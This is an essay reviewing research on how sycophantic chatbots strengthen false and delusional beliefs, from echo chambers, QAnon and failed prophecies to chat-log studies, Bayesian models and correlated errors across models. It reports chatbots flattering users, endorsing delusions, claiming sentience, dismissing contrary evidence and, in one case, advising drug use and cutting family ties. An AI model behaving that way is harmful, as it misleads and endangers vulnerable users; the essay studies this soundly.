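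Nguyen's account is mainly a philosophical analysis that relies on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of American conservative media. It does not measure how many members of an echo chamber reject evidence. Nguyen warns that contrary evidence may even strengthen an echo chamber, and one experiment that Sunstein and Hastie cite seems to support this. Correcting the false claim about "death panels" in the Affordable Care Act increased belief in the claim among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Their participants were not members of one committed group, so a correction could still backfire in a forum like the Pizzagate one, though this is probably not the normal response.

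By inference, members who distrust other authorities could still come to trust a chatbot as one. The chatbot could then either explain away every objection or present evidence that members would reject if it came from a scientist.

### QAnon

QAnon grew out of the same circles as Pizzagate. In October 2017 an anonymous person, later known as Q, began to post on the message board 4chan and claimed to have access to government secrets. The posts described a hidden war between Donald Trump and a ring of child abusers in politics and the media. By December 2020 there were nearly 5,000 posts, and many consisted of abbreviations, leading questions and hints.

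Followers had to work out what the hints meant. They called the posts "crumbs" and the people who assembled them "bakers". Someone might match a phrase from Q with a time stamp, a misspelling in one of Trump's tweets, or a hand gesture in a photograph, and others would praise the find and extend it. People whose interpretations became popular gained large audiences on YouTube and Twitter, and some earned money from books and merchandise. Members therefore had a reason to find connections and little reason to call them coincidences. They also enjoyed feeling that they had worked out the answer themselves, even when hundreds of others had guided them to it.

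Q's predictions failed from the start. Early posts indicated that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested, but she was not. Q wrote that some disinformation was necessary to mislead the enemy, so followers could see a failed prediction as part of the plan. Because the posts were vague, followers could also blame their own reading of them. When Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 without the mass arrests that many had expected, some followers publicly gave up, while others moved the date to 4 March.

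Like most conspiracy beliefs, and unlike a typical delusion, QAnon was about the world rather than the individual believer, and it was social from the start. Even the role of "digital soldier" that it offered followers was open to anyone. A chatbot could blur this difference between conspiracy beliefs and delusions by acting as an interpreter for one person, finding a hidden pattern in an evening without a crowd of followers and relating it to that person's own life. This is an inference from how QAnon worked.

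### What happens when a prophecy fails

The most famous account of a group after a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group under cover. No saucers arrived, and early that morning Martin announced a new message that the world would be spared because the group had spread so much light. The psychologists reported that the committed members kept their faith and began to seek converts, though they had previously avoided publicity. They proposed that winning converts eased the discomfort of having been wrong, which Festinger called cognitive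 dissonance.

Festinger's papers were sealed until early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. Thomas Kelly uses them in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's circle had sought followers well before December. Her follower Charles Laughead wrote to magazines and announced a book, and members pressed five visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the 144,000 whom the saucers would save.

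The psychologists also influenced what they were supposed to observe. Martin's group treated Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and left the house. He then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the light. The group broke up soon afterwards. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to physically pick her up. None of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prediction.

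Later studies of other groups mostly support Kelly's view. A Pentecostal group did not start recruiting after its prophecy failed, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less. J. Gordon Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), argued that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies. Kelly replies that two of Melton's five examples fell apart at once and a third lost many members. He adds that scholars can find surviving groups more easily than extinct ones, which biases the record towards survival.

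Part of the original claim survives. Kelly accepts that members kept up their belief for several days, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space. He doesn't count their belief in the messages as persistence, because such ideas were common among UFO enthusiasts and only the prophecy itself had failed. This is a reasonable test of what Festinger, Riecken and Schachter claimed. But Martin gave up the date while still trusting the source of the prophecy, and that matters most for shared false beliefs generally. Melton's article opens with a message dated 1985 from "Mrs. Keech", the book's pseudonym for Martin, which still warns of fires and floods. The case is therefore fair evidence that a few core members can give up a prediction and still trust its source, though it is poor evidence that failure makes believers recruit.

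Kelly's archive also includes a case in which observers unintentionally lent support to a false belief. One paid observer, Elizabeth Williams, introduced herself with an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Her arrival and that of another observer impressed Martin, who took them as independent confirmation, although both had come because of a study of Martin's prophecy. A chatbot that affirms a group's belief might impress its members in the same way, though this is only an analogy.

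### Joining and leaving

Personal contact seems to matter when people join conspiracy communities. *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?* (Phadke, Samory and Mitra, 2021) compared 30,000 Reddit users who later joined one of 56 such communities with 30,000 similar users who did not. The strongest social predictors of joining were direct exchanges with members and a marginal position in other communities, and they predicted joining better than individual characteristics did. The study was observational, so some users may have sought out members because they were already interested.

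The same three researchers studied doubt in *Characterizing Social Imaginaries and Self-Disclosures of Dissonance* (2021), using 1.2 million posts and comments from 12 QAnon communities on Reddit. Users who expressed doubt went on to post less and tended to leave. That doesn't prove they gave up the belief, since people also stop posting when they lose interest or move to another site after a ban. Their departure may still make it harder for those who stay to disagree. If the doubters on the magnet forum leave one by one, the next person with a doubt will face a unanimous majority, as Asch's subjects did.

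Nguyen expects members of an echo chamber to find leaving especially hard, because they must reconsider whom they trust as well as what they believe. His example of someone who left is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and was expected to become a leader of the movement. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson invited Black to his Shabbat dinners. Black kept coming and eventually renounced white nationalism in public. Nguyen thinks the invitation gave Black a reason to trust an outsider, and that this trust made it possible to take outside evidence seriously. This is only one case, and friendship may not be the only way out, since conversations with a chatbot have also reduced conspiracy beliefs in experiments. But someone who leaves a group of fellow believers may need company as well as arguments, and Stevenson could offer Black both.

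## How does a chatbot strengthen a false belief in a single user?

People alone with a chatbot have no majority to conform to and no fellow believers to impress, yet some have become as certain as anyone on the magnet forum. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, both on the chatbot's advice. Research on how this happens has covered only single users, real or simulated.

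### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the chatbot's faults alone cannot explain such cases, because the user's biases also contribute. People give more weight to information that fits what they already believe, and they tend to reason towards comforting conclusions. The people whose preferences shape a chatbot's training have the same biases, which helps to explain why chatbots are sycophantic.

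Suppose Ruth writes that her wheel might be a discovery. The chatbot agrees in fluent, confident prose, and she takes the reply for the opinion of a well-read outsider. She writes back with less doubt, so the chatbot's next reply starts from a bolder claim. After ten rounds she is much more certain, although no new evidence about the wheel has come up.

Dohnány and colleagues think that attachment strengthens the loop. A user who comes to see the chatbot as a friend may question its replies less and spend less time with people who would object. They concede there is little direct evidence for this. In one study they cite, people's beliefs shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and whether they thought it was conscious mattered less.

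*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) accepts that chatbots can reinforce false beliefs, but criticises accounts like this one for focusing on particular beliefs. The criticism applies better to Torres, who lost confidence in the whole world around him, than to Ruth, whose false belief is about one machine.

To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play the chatbot. Instructions set how paranoid the simulated user was, and each conversation began with the user saying that coworkers had left them out of a lunch, perhaps on purpose. The chatbot was instructed to adopt one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. The researchers ran 300 conversations of ten turns, and a third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

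In conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing the user, paranoia in a chatbot message predicted paranoia in the simulated user's next message (a coefficient of 0.374), and the simulated user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's (0.450). These estimates account for each side's own earlier paranoia and for the pairing of personas. The result shows that two programs can reinforce each other's paranoia. It is weak evidence about people, as the researchers acknowledge, because a language model playing a user also fits its messages to the conversation so far. Some chatbot personas also had instructions to encourage the paranoia, which real chatbots normally don't have.

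### What the chat logs of 19 users contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from chatbot use. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. The logs were collected partly through a survey and partly through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such users. They hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest of which runs to 5,067 messages. Where the logs identified the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o, so current chatbots may behave differently.

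The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Because there were too many messages to label by hand, they had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. They applied a code to a message if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

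They then checked 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, with three people judging each message. The program agreed with the majority in 77.9 percent of cases. Most of its errors were false alarms, which were much more common for some codes than for others. The right-hand column of the table shows how many of the flagged messages in this check the human readers confirmed.

| What the message does | Average share of messages | Confirmed in the check |
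|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot brings in themes such as awakening or emergence | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims abilities it lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
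| Chatbot explains away contrary evidence | 2.7% | none flagged |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figures for praise and for claims of sentience are therefore fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance may be much too high. In these logs, the chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of their messages than the users did. The chatbots seldom argued against contrary evidence, perhaps because users seldom presented any.

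One user who had become convinced that AI was sentient showed a chatbot articles and the views of acquaintances who disagreed. The chatbot dismissed both and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress. Nguyen describes echo chamber leaders who discredit outsiders in advance, and the chatbot did much the same for a single user, without any group.

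Another user started by writing a screenplay with the chatbot, then fell in love with one of the characters. The experiment with paid and playful messages about Michael suggested that people can play a part without coming to believe it, but this user's experience is a reason not to assume the same holds over months of role-play.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to write them.

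All 19 people had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so we can't tell from the logs which of these behaviours are unusual. Praise, for example, may be almost as common in conversations about recipes.

### Four paths of influence

The frequencies do not show whether the chatbots led the users or followed them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using chat logs from 19 people that contained 390,447 messages, labelled in the same way. For each message, they recorded only whether it endorsed a delusion. They then built a statistical model that predicts whether a message will endorse a delusion based on whether earlier ones did.

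The model has four paths of influence. A delusional message from the chatbot can make the user's later messages more likely to be delusional, and a user's message can do the same to the chatbot's. Each side's delusional messages can also affect its own later ones. Every delusional message adds to a running total on its path, and that total shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the affected party takes a turn. The total grows when delusional messages follow each other so quickly that each arrives before the effect of the last has faded.

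Each path has a strength, which is how much the running total counts, and a half-life, which is the number of turns until a message loses half its effect. Mehta and colleagues measure strength in log-odds, a scale on which adding 0.69 doubles the odds that a message is delusional.

| Path | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence | Messages with odds raised at least sevenfold |
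|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 25.8% |

A user's delusional message has by far the strongest immediate effect, but it loses almost four-fifths of that effect with each further reply. The chatbot's effect on the user starts much weaker but fades more slowly, and after about two turns it is larger. The effect of a single chatbot message is still short-lived, and the chatbot's influence lasts because it keeps producing delusional messages.

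Over whole conversations, the largest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This effect loses only about a quarter of its strength per turn, and its average of 1.09 means that the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push. If Ruth declares her wheel a triumph on Monday and asks a neutral question about bearings on Tuesday in the same conversation, the chatbot's input still contains its own praise from Monday, so it is likely to praise the wheel again.

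They conclude from this that a chatbot needs to recover after it has gone along with a user who is prone to delusions. Public discussion mostly blames sycophancy, and existing evaluations typically examine how a chatbot answers a simulated user of this kind.

The researchers tested whether the chatbots affected the users at all by removing that influence from the model and fitting it again. The fit became much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom), but with so many messages, even a slight influence would pass this test. The average size of the influence, 0.38 log-odds, is more informative. It raises the odds of a delusional user message by about half.

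The labels may exaggerate some of these effects. The labelling program received the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the program more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. The effect of a standing instruction could also look like the chatbot's earlier messages influencing its later ones. One user in the logs pasted the same ritual text into many conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality, and that text could have kept the replies delusional regardless of what the chatbot had written earlier.

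### Why a perfectly rational user can be misled

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether a chatbot can strengthen false beliefs only in careless or unwell people. The user in the model reasons without mistakes by following Bayes' rule, which specifies exactly how far each piece of evidence should move a belief.

The model concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether Ruth's wheel can run forever. In truth it can't. Each round has four steps:

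1. Ruth states an opinion. The chance that she says the wheel works equals her current confidence that it does.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π (pi) it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion Ruth has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
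4. Ruth updates her confidence. She assumes that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Ruth starts out 50 percent confident that the wheel works. Each report has a 60 percent chance of being favourable if the wheel works and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't, so a favourable report multiplies her odds by 1.5 and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. Her confidence therefore depends only on the number of favourable reports minus the number of unfavourable ones.

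| Reports for the wheel minus reports against | Ruth's confidence that it works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 12 | 99% |

Suppose π is 1, so the chatbot always flatters. Ruth happens to say that the wheel works, the chatbot supports her, and her confidence that it works rises to 60 percent. She is now more likely to say so again in the next round, which would raise her confidence to 69 percent. If she voices a doubt instead, the chatbot supports the doubt and her confidence falls back to 50 percent. Each step makes another in the same direction more likely, so early chance decides which way she goes, even if the chatbot has no aim of convincing her.

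Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always flattered. Even a π of 0.1 raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm than a flattering one at every level of π.

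They then tried two remedies. The first, which limited the chatbot to true evidence, lowered the rate, but not to that of an impartial chatbot. An impartial chatbot gives Ruth misleading evidence 40 percent of the time, so she reaches the truth in the long run. When she says that the wheel works, a truthful flatterer can support her if at least one of the two pieces of evidence is misleading, which happens 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Most of the replies to her false opinion therefore support it, even though they are all true, and she is misled because she treats selected evidence as random.

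The other remedy was a warning, which lowered the rate far more. The warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and she estimates how often it does so as the conversation goes on. If the chatbot flatters her nearly all the time, she notices and stops learning from it. A chatbot that flatters her up to about half the time is more dangerous, because its honest replies lead her to place some trust in it. Chandra and colleagues compare it to a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to present. A judge who knows that the prosecutor does this will still convict more often than if the evidence were complete.

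Combining the remedies did not remove the risk either. For a warned user, a flattering chatbot that stated only facts was even more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because its flattery was harder to detect. Torres and Allan Brooks, a user who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept their beliefs for a time.

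The researchers regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist being misled, but that holds only inside the conversation. The simulated user has no other source of evidence, whereas Ruth can put the wheel on a bench and time it. The model shows that sycophancy is enough to mislead a sane and careful person who relies on the chatbot alone, but its percentages don't estimate how often this happens.

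### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea on people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their mathematical argument concerns a chatbot that chooses examples to fit the user's guess. Suppose 30 percent of users favour a certain wrong guess after seeing the first evidence. If the chatbot then gives each user an example generated from their own guess, the average belief in that wrong guess across all users stays at 30 percent, so as a group they get no closer to the truth. But each user becomes surer of their initial guess as they see more examples that fit it.

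In the experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants typed their guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions between participants.

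| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% | not reported |
| Show sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A user who guessed that the rule was "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 from a confirming chatbot and 2-8-14 from a contradicting one. Both sequences obey the true rule, so neither chatbot gave false information. The ordinary chatbot was not told to agree with users, but its users did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often.

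The results suggest that the choice of examples matters more than praise, since people did no worse with the praising chatbot than with the ordinary one. Even a polite, unexcited chatbot would make Ruth more certain if it suggested only tests her wheel was bound to pass.

Some of the differences are uncertain. The gap in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance, and 16 percent of people in the random condition never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent in the confirming condition. The ordinary chatbot may also have chosen fitting examples because it treated the guess as a request for verification rather than because of a learned habit of pleasing people, though the effect on the participant would be the same. A five-minute number puzzle is also very different from a belief that someone has built their life around.

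### Would these users have become ill anyway?

The main rival explanation, from Mehta and colleagues, is that the users were already developing delusions, which would have taken much the same course whatever the chatbot replied. Patients have long worked radio and television into their delusions, but this does not mean that the broadcasts made them ill. The idea of an awakened AI may likewise be only the newest material for delusions.

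Individual cases seldom establish whether a chatbot strengthened a delusion. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. He was diagnosed with a substance-induced manic episode, which would explain the delusions without any chatbot. But the chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which could have worsened the episode or delayed his treatment even if the chatbot had no part in starting it.

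*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The order of events is consistent with the chatbot having influenced her delusions. However, she had also had a week of cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia, with a slight fever, so a physical illness could have contributed.

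The chat logs of the 19 users have the same limitation on a larger scale. They can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot, because that would require a comparison with similar people at a similar point who used a different chatbot or none. Mehta and colleagues rely on timing instead, showing that a model predicts the user's later messages better when it includes the chatbot's earlier messages as well as the user's own. A cause has to come before its effect, so this is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but a hidden factor could produce the same pattern. For example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights might send messages that hint at a growing delusion. The chatbot turns the hints into an explicit claim, and an hour later the user makes the claim too. The chatbot's message came first, but the lack of sleep might have led the user to the same claim anyway. Mehta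 and colleagues say that they have not proved causation, and that an experiment that tried to induce such delusions would be unethical.

Batista and Griffiths assigned people to chatbots at random, so their experiment can show that the replies caused the change in confidence, but not that replies cause psychosis. Chandra and colleagues show that a false belief can grow in this way without any illness or error of reasoning. Their result doesn't establish whether the real users resembled their ideal one.

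Larger clinical studies have only begun. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the records of an American medical centre, describes the existing evidence as mostly case reports, viewpoints and simulations, with one published analysis from Denmark. Medical records can help establish how often doctors see these patients, but they can't show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

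Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, provisionally propose that the vulnerability and the chatbot interact, whereas the objection assumes that only one of them is responsible. Arnone and colleagues similarly suggested that the inducer may only have triggered the illness in human recipients. A chatbot could also prolong or harden a delusion that it did not start. Mehta and colleagues point out that many healthy people have odd ideas, and that whether an idea is a clinical problem depends mostly on how firmly someone holds it, how much it occupies them and how much distress it causes. They think chatbots may increase conviction and preoccupation, but their labels record what people wrote, not how strongly they believed it.

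The objection is strongest for people who were already manic, intoxicated or psychotic when the long conversations began, and much weaker for someone like Ruth, whose mistake about a magnet wheel can be explained without illness.

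## What changes when several believers use the same chatbot?

When Ruth and Daniel both believe in the wheel, each also hears what the other's chatbot wrote and may take it as new evidence. No published experiment appears to have tested a sycophantic chatbot on several people who share a false belief. The evidence comes from arithmetic, mathematical models, experiments in which people used other kinds of chatbot, and experiments in which language models answer each other.

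### Three endorsements or one?

Suppose a third friend, Nora, gives the wheel a 20 percent chance of working. She knows that a chatbot endorses 90 percent of true claims of this kind and 60 percent of false ones. An endorsement is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the wheel works as if it doesn't (0.9 ÷ 0.6), so by Bayes' rule she should multiply her odds by 1.5. One endorsement raises them from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 0.375, a probability of 27 percent.

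Now all three friends ask the chatbot, and each gets an endorsement. If the replies were independent, Nora should multiply her odds by 1.5 three times, which takes her to 46 percent. But Daniel and Nora pasted in Ruth's notes, and all three use the same model, so whatever in the notes led to the first endorsement probably led to the others too. If the second and third replies were certain to repeat the first, they gave Nora no new evidence, and she should have stopped at 27 percent instead of adding 19 points from false corroboration.

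| What Nora has seen | Her odds multiply by | Her belief should be |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 20% |
| One answer, repeated three times | 1.5 | 27% |
| Three independent answers | 3.4 | 46% |
| One endorsement that Ruth picked from three independent tries | 1.07 | 21% |
| Any number of endorsements from a chatbot that always agrees | 1 | 20% |

In the fourth row, Ruth asks three times and shares a screenshot of only a favourable reply. She will get at least one such reply 99.9 percent of the time when the claim is true and 93.6 percent of the time when it is false, so the screenshot is almost no evidence about the wheel. In the last row, the chatbot endorses false claims as often as true ones, so Nora's confidence in the claim should stay at 20 percent however many friends report that the chatbot agrees. Batista and Griffiths made the same point about single users. A group may find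 this problem harder to notice, because Nora can know that her own chatbot flatters her and still think Daniel's is neutral.

All these figures are invented, but people do make this mistake. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite experiments by Fehrler and colleagues in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), 348 participants predicted strangers' incomes, reoffending or dating choices. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI programs, each right 70 percent of the time, and could change their answers. Three advisers improved accuracy over one, but five gave no further improvement. People relied on the advisers too much when they largely agreed, and a single dissenting program reduced the pressure to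 conform. The participants worked alone and had no prior belief to defend, so the result concerns one person using several AI advisers.

### Would a different chatbot help?

Nora might think that a chatbot from another company gives her a proper second opinion. It gives her part of one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of models and *r* the average correlation:

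independent votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would carry less than 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same material was 5.8 votes, so people repeated each other's mistakes much less. In Nora's terms, nine independent endorsements would take her from 20 to 91 percent, but 2.2 would take her only to about 38 percent. (This is a rough conversion, since the formula measures errors in a vote and not the weight of evidence.)

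Other tests gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong. More accurate models were also more correlated with each other, so progress in AI may not make a second chatbot more independent. These tests used set questions and had no user who wanted a particular answer, so Ruth's enthusiastic notes would add another shared cause of error.

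Unanimous agreement can be a warning sign. According to the formula of Sasahara and colleagues, if forty independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 92 percent of cases. If forty members of the magnet forum all report that their chatbots approve of the wheel, the lack of dissent suggests that the answers have a common source. There are more innocent explanations, such as a very easy question. Members whose chatbots objected may also have kept quiet.

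Independence shrinks further when one chatbot's answer goes into another's input, as when Daniel pastes in the reply that Ruth received. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models. Three copies of each model answered a question, then either read each other's answers or reconsidered alone. After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had first disagreed, the three copies that read each other's answers were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for those that reconsidered alone. In a shorter version with three rounds, reading each other's answers raised accuracy over a simple vote by about one percentage point at best. It also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than reconsidering alone did.

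### How two feedback loops can join

False corroboration concerns how much one person should believe at a given moment. A simple model shows how belief might develop when two people keep talking to each other and to their chatbots. Let *h* be the strength of a person's belief and *c* the strength of the chatbot's affirmation, with zero meaning none. In each round:

- next *h* = 0.7*h* + 0.2*c*
- next *c* = 0.4*h* + 0.5*c*

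Each round, Ruth keeps 70 percent of her belief and adds 20 percent of the chatbot's affirmation. The chatbot's affirmation depends partly on her belief and partly on its own earlier replies. If both start at 1, both fall to 0.9 after one round, 0.81 after two, and so on. The loop slows the decline of her belief but can't stop it.

Ruth is now linked to Daniel, who has the same kind of loop, and each adds 0.15 of the other's belief in every round. If they start out equally convinced, each person's belief in the next round is 0.85*h* + 0.2*c*. The long-run factor per round, λ, is the larger solution of (λ − 0.85)(λ − 0.5) = 0.2 × 0.4, which is about 1.01, so the belief now grows.

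| Arrangement | Factor per round | Effect in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Both linked, each with a chatbot | 1.01 | Belief doubles in about 92 rounds |
| Human link cut, each with a chatbot | 0.90 | Halves in about 7 rounds |
| Both linked, one without a chatbot | 0.96 | Halves in about 17 rounds |
| Both linked, neither with a chatbot | 0.85 | Halves in 4 to 5 rounds |

The belief lasts only when the friendship and the chatbots sustain it together. It fades if the two friends lose contact or if either stops using their chatbot, though at very different speeds. It fades most slowly when only one friend gives up the chatbot, because that friend still hears from the other, whose chatbot continues to affirm the belief.

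The numbers were chosen to illustrate this possibility, and nobody has measured them. The result is also sensitive to small changes. If each friend added 0.14 of the other's belief, the belief would stay level, and with anything less it would fade. If Nora joined and each friend added 0.15 of both others' beliefs, the factor would rise to 1.13. That assumes a second friend's support counts for as much as the first's, which is doubtful, since increasing the number of opponents beyond three made little difference to Asch's subjects. The model also leaves out any upper limit on belief and any evidence from the wheel.

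Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, present a much fuller model of the same kind. They believe it is the first in which people have both a sycophantic chatbot and social neighbours. In the model, each person's belief tends to settle either near the truth or in a stable false state, but random events disturb it and conformity pulls it towards the neighbours' beliefs. In simulations of 1,000 people, the average belief stayed in the false state unless the researchers added "teachers", a small number of well-connected people who move steadily towards the truth whatever their neighbours think.

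Ghosh and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed effort between reaching more of the network and getting teachers to change their minds faster. If the teachers start out mistaken enough, a few very well-connected ones who learn quickly work better than many who learn slowly. The model uses no data on real people, and its teachers can't be swayed by others, which makes correcting a false belief easier than it would be among friends. Still, it suggests that who gives up the false belief first may matter more than how many people do.

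### Settling disputes and quoting answers

Friends who disagree can ask the chatbot to decide, but if they ask separately, it may agree with each of them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave a chatbot two opposite opening messages on each of 30 decision tasks. The chatbot tended to agree with the user on 26 tasks and to disagree on one. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) examines an especially clear form of this, in which a model is given each side of the same personal conflict and contradicts itself by telling both people that they did nothing wrong.

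Such rulings could either break up a group of believers or strengthen it. In the two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which had 1,604 participants in total, people who discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. If Ruth and Daniel quarrelled over who had invented the wheel, their chatbots might drive them apart. But if Daniel began to doubt the wheel, Ruth's chatbot might support her against the one person well placed to change her mind. Sycophantic chatbots may also make human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot designed to support users' views with a neutral one, and reports that this effect develops over time. None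 of these experiments involved a group with a shared false belief.

In a shared thread, the chatbot can't privately tell each friend that they are right, but it may still do harm by accepting an assumption they share. Suppose Ruth thinks the wheel draws its energy from the Earth's magnetic field, Daniel thinks the energy comes from empty space, and they ask the chatbot who is right. A reply that weighs the two theories leaves both friends surer that the wheel is drawing energy from somewhere, which is the main error, even if one of them accepts that their own theory was wrong. This is an inference from how chatbots respond to the wording of a question, and nobody seems to have tested it with groups.

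Quoted answers create a different problem because the reader doesn't see the messages that produced them. Ruth may have asked for "the three most promising explanations" of the wheel, but Daniel sees only three explanations in confident prose. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models this with a network of people whose opinions range from 0 to 1. In every round, each person averages their original opinion with the opinions their neighbours appear to hold. If the neighbours write with AI, those are the opinions in the AI's text, which may differ from the ones in their prompts.

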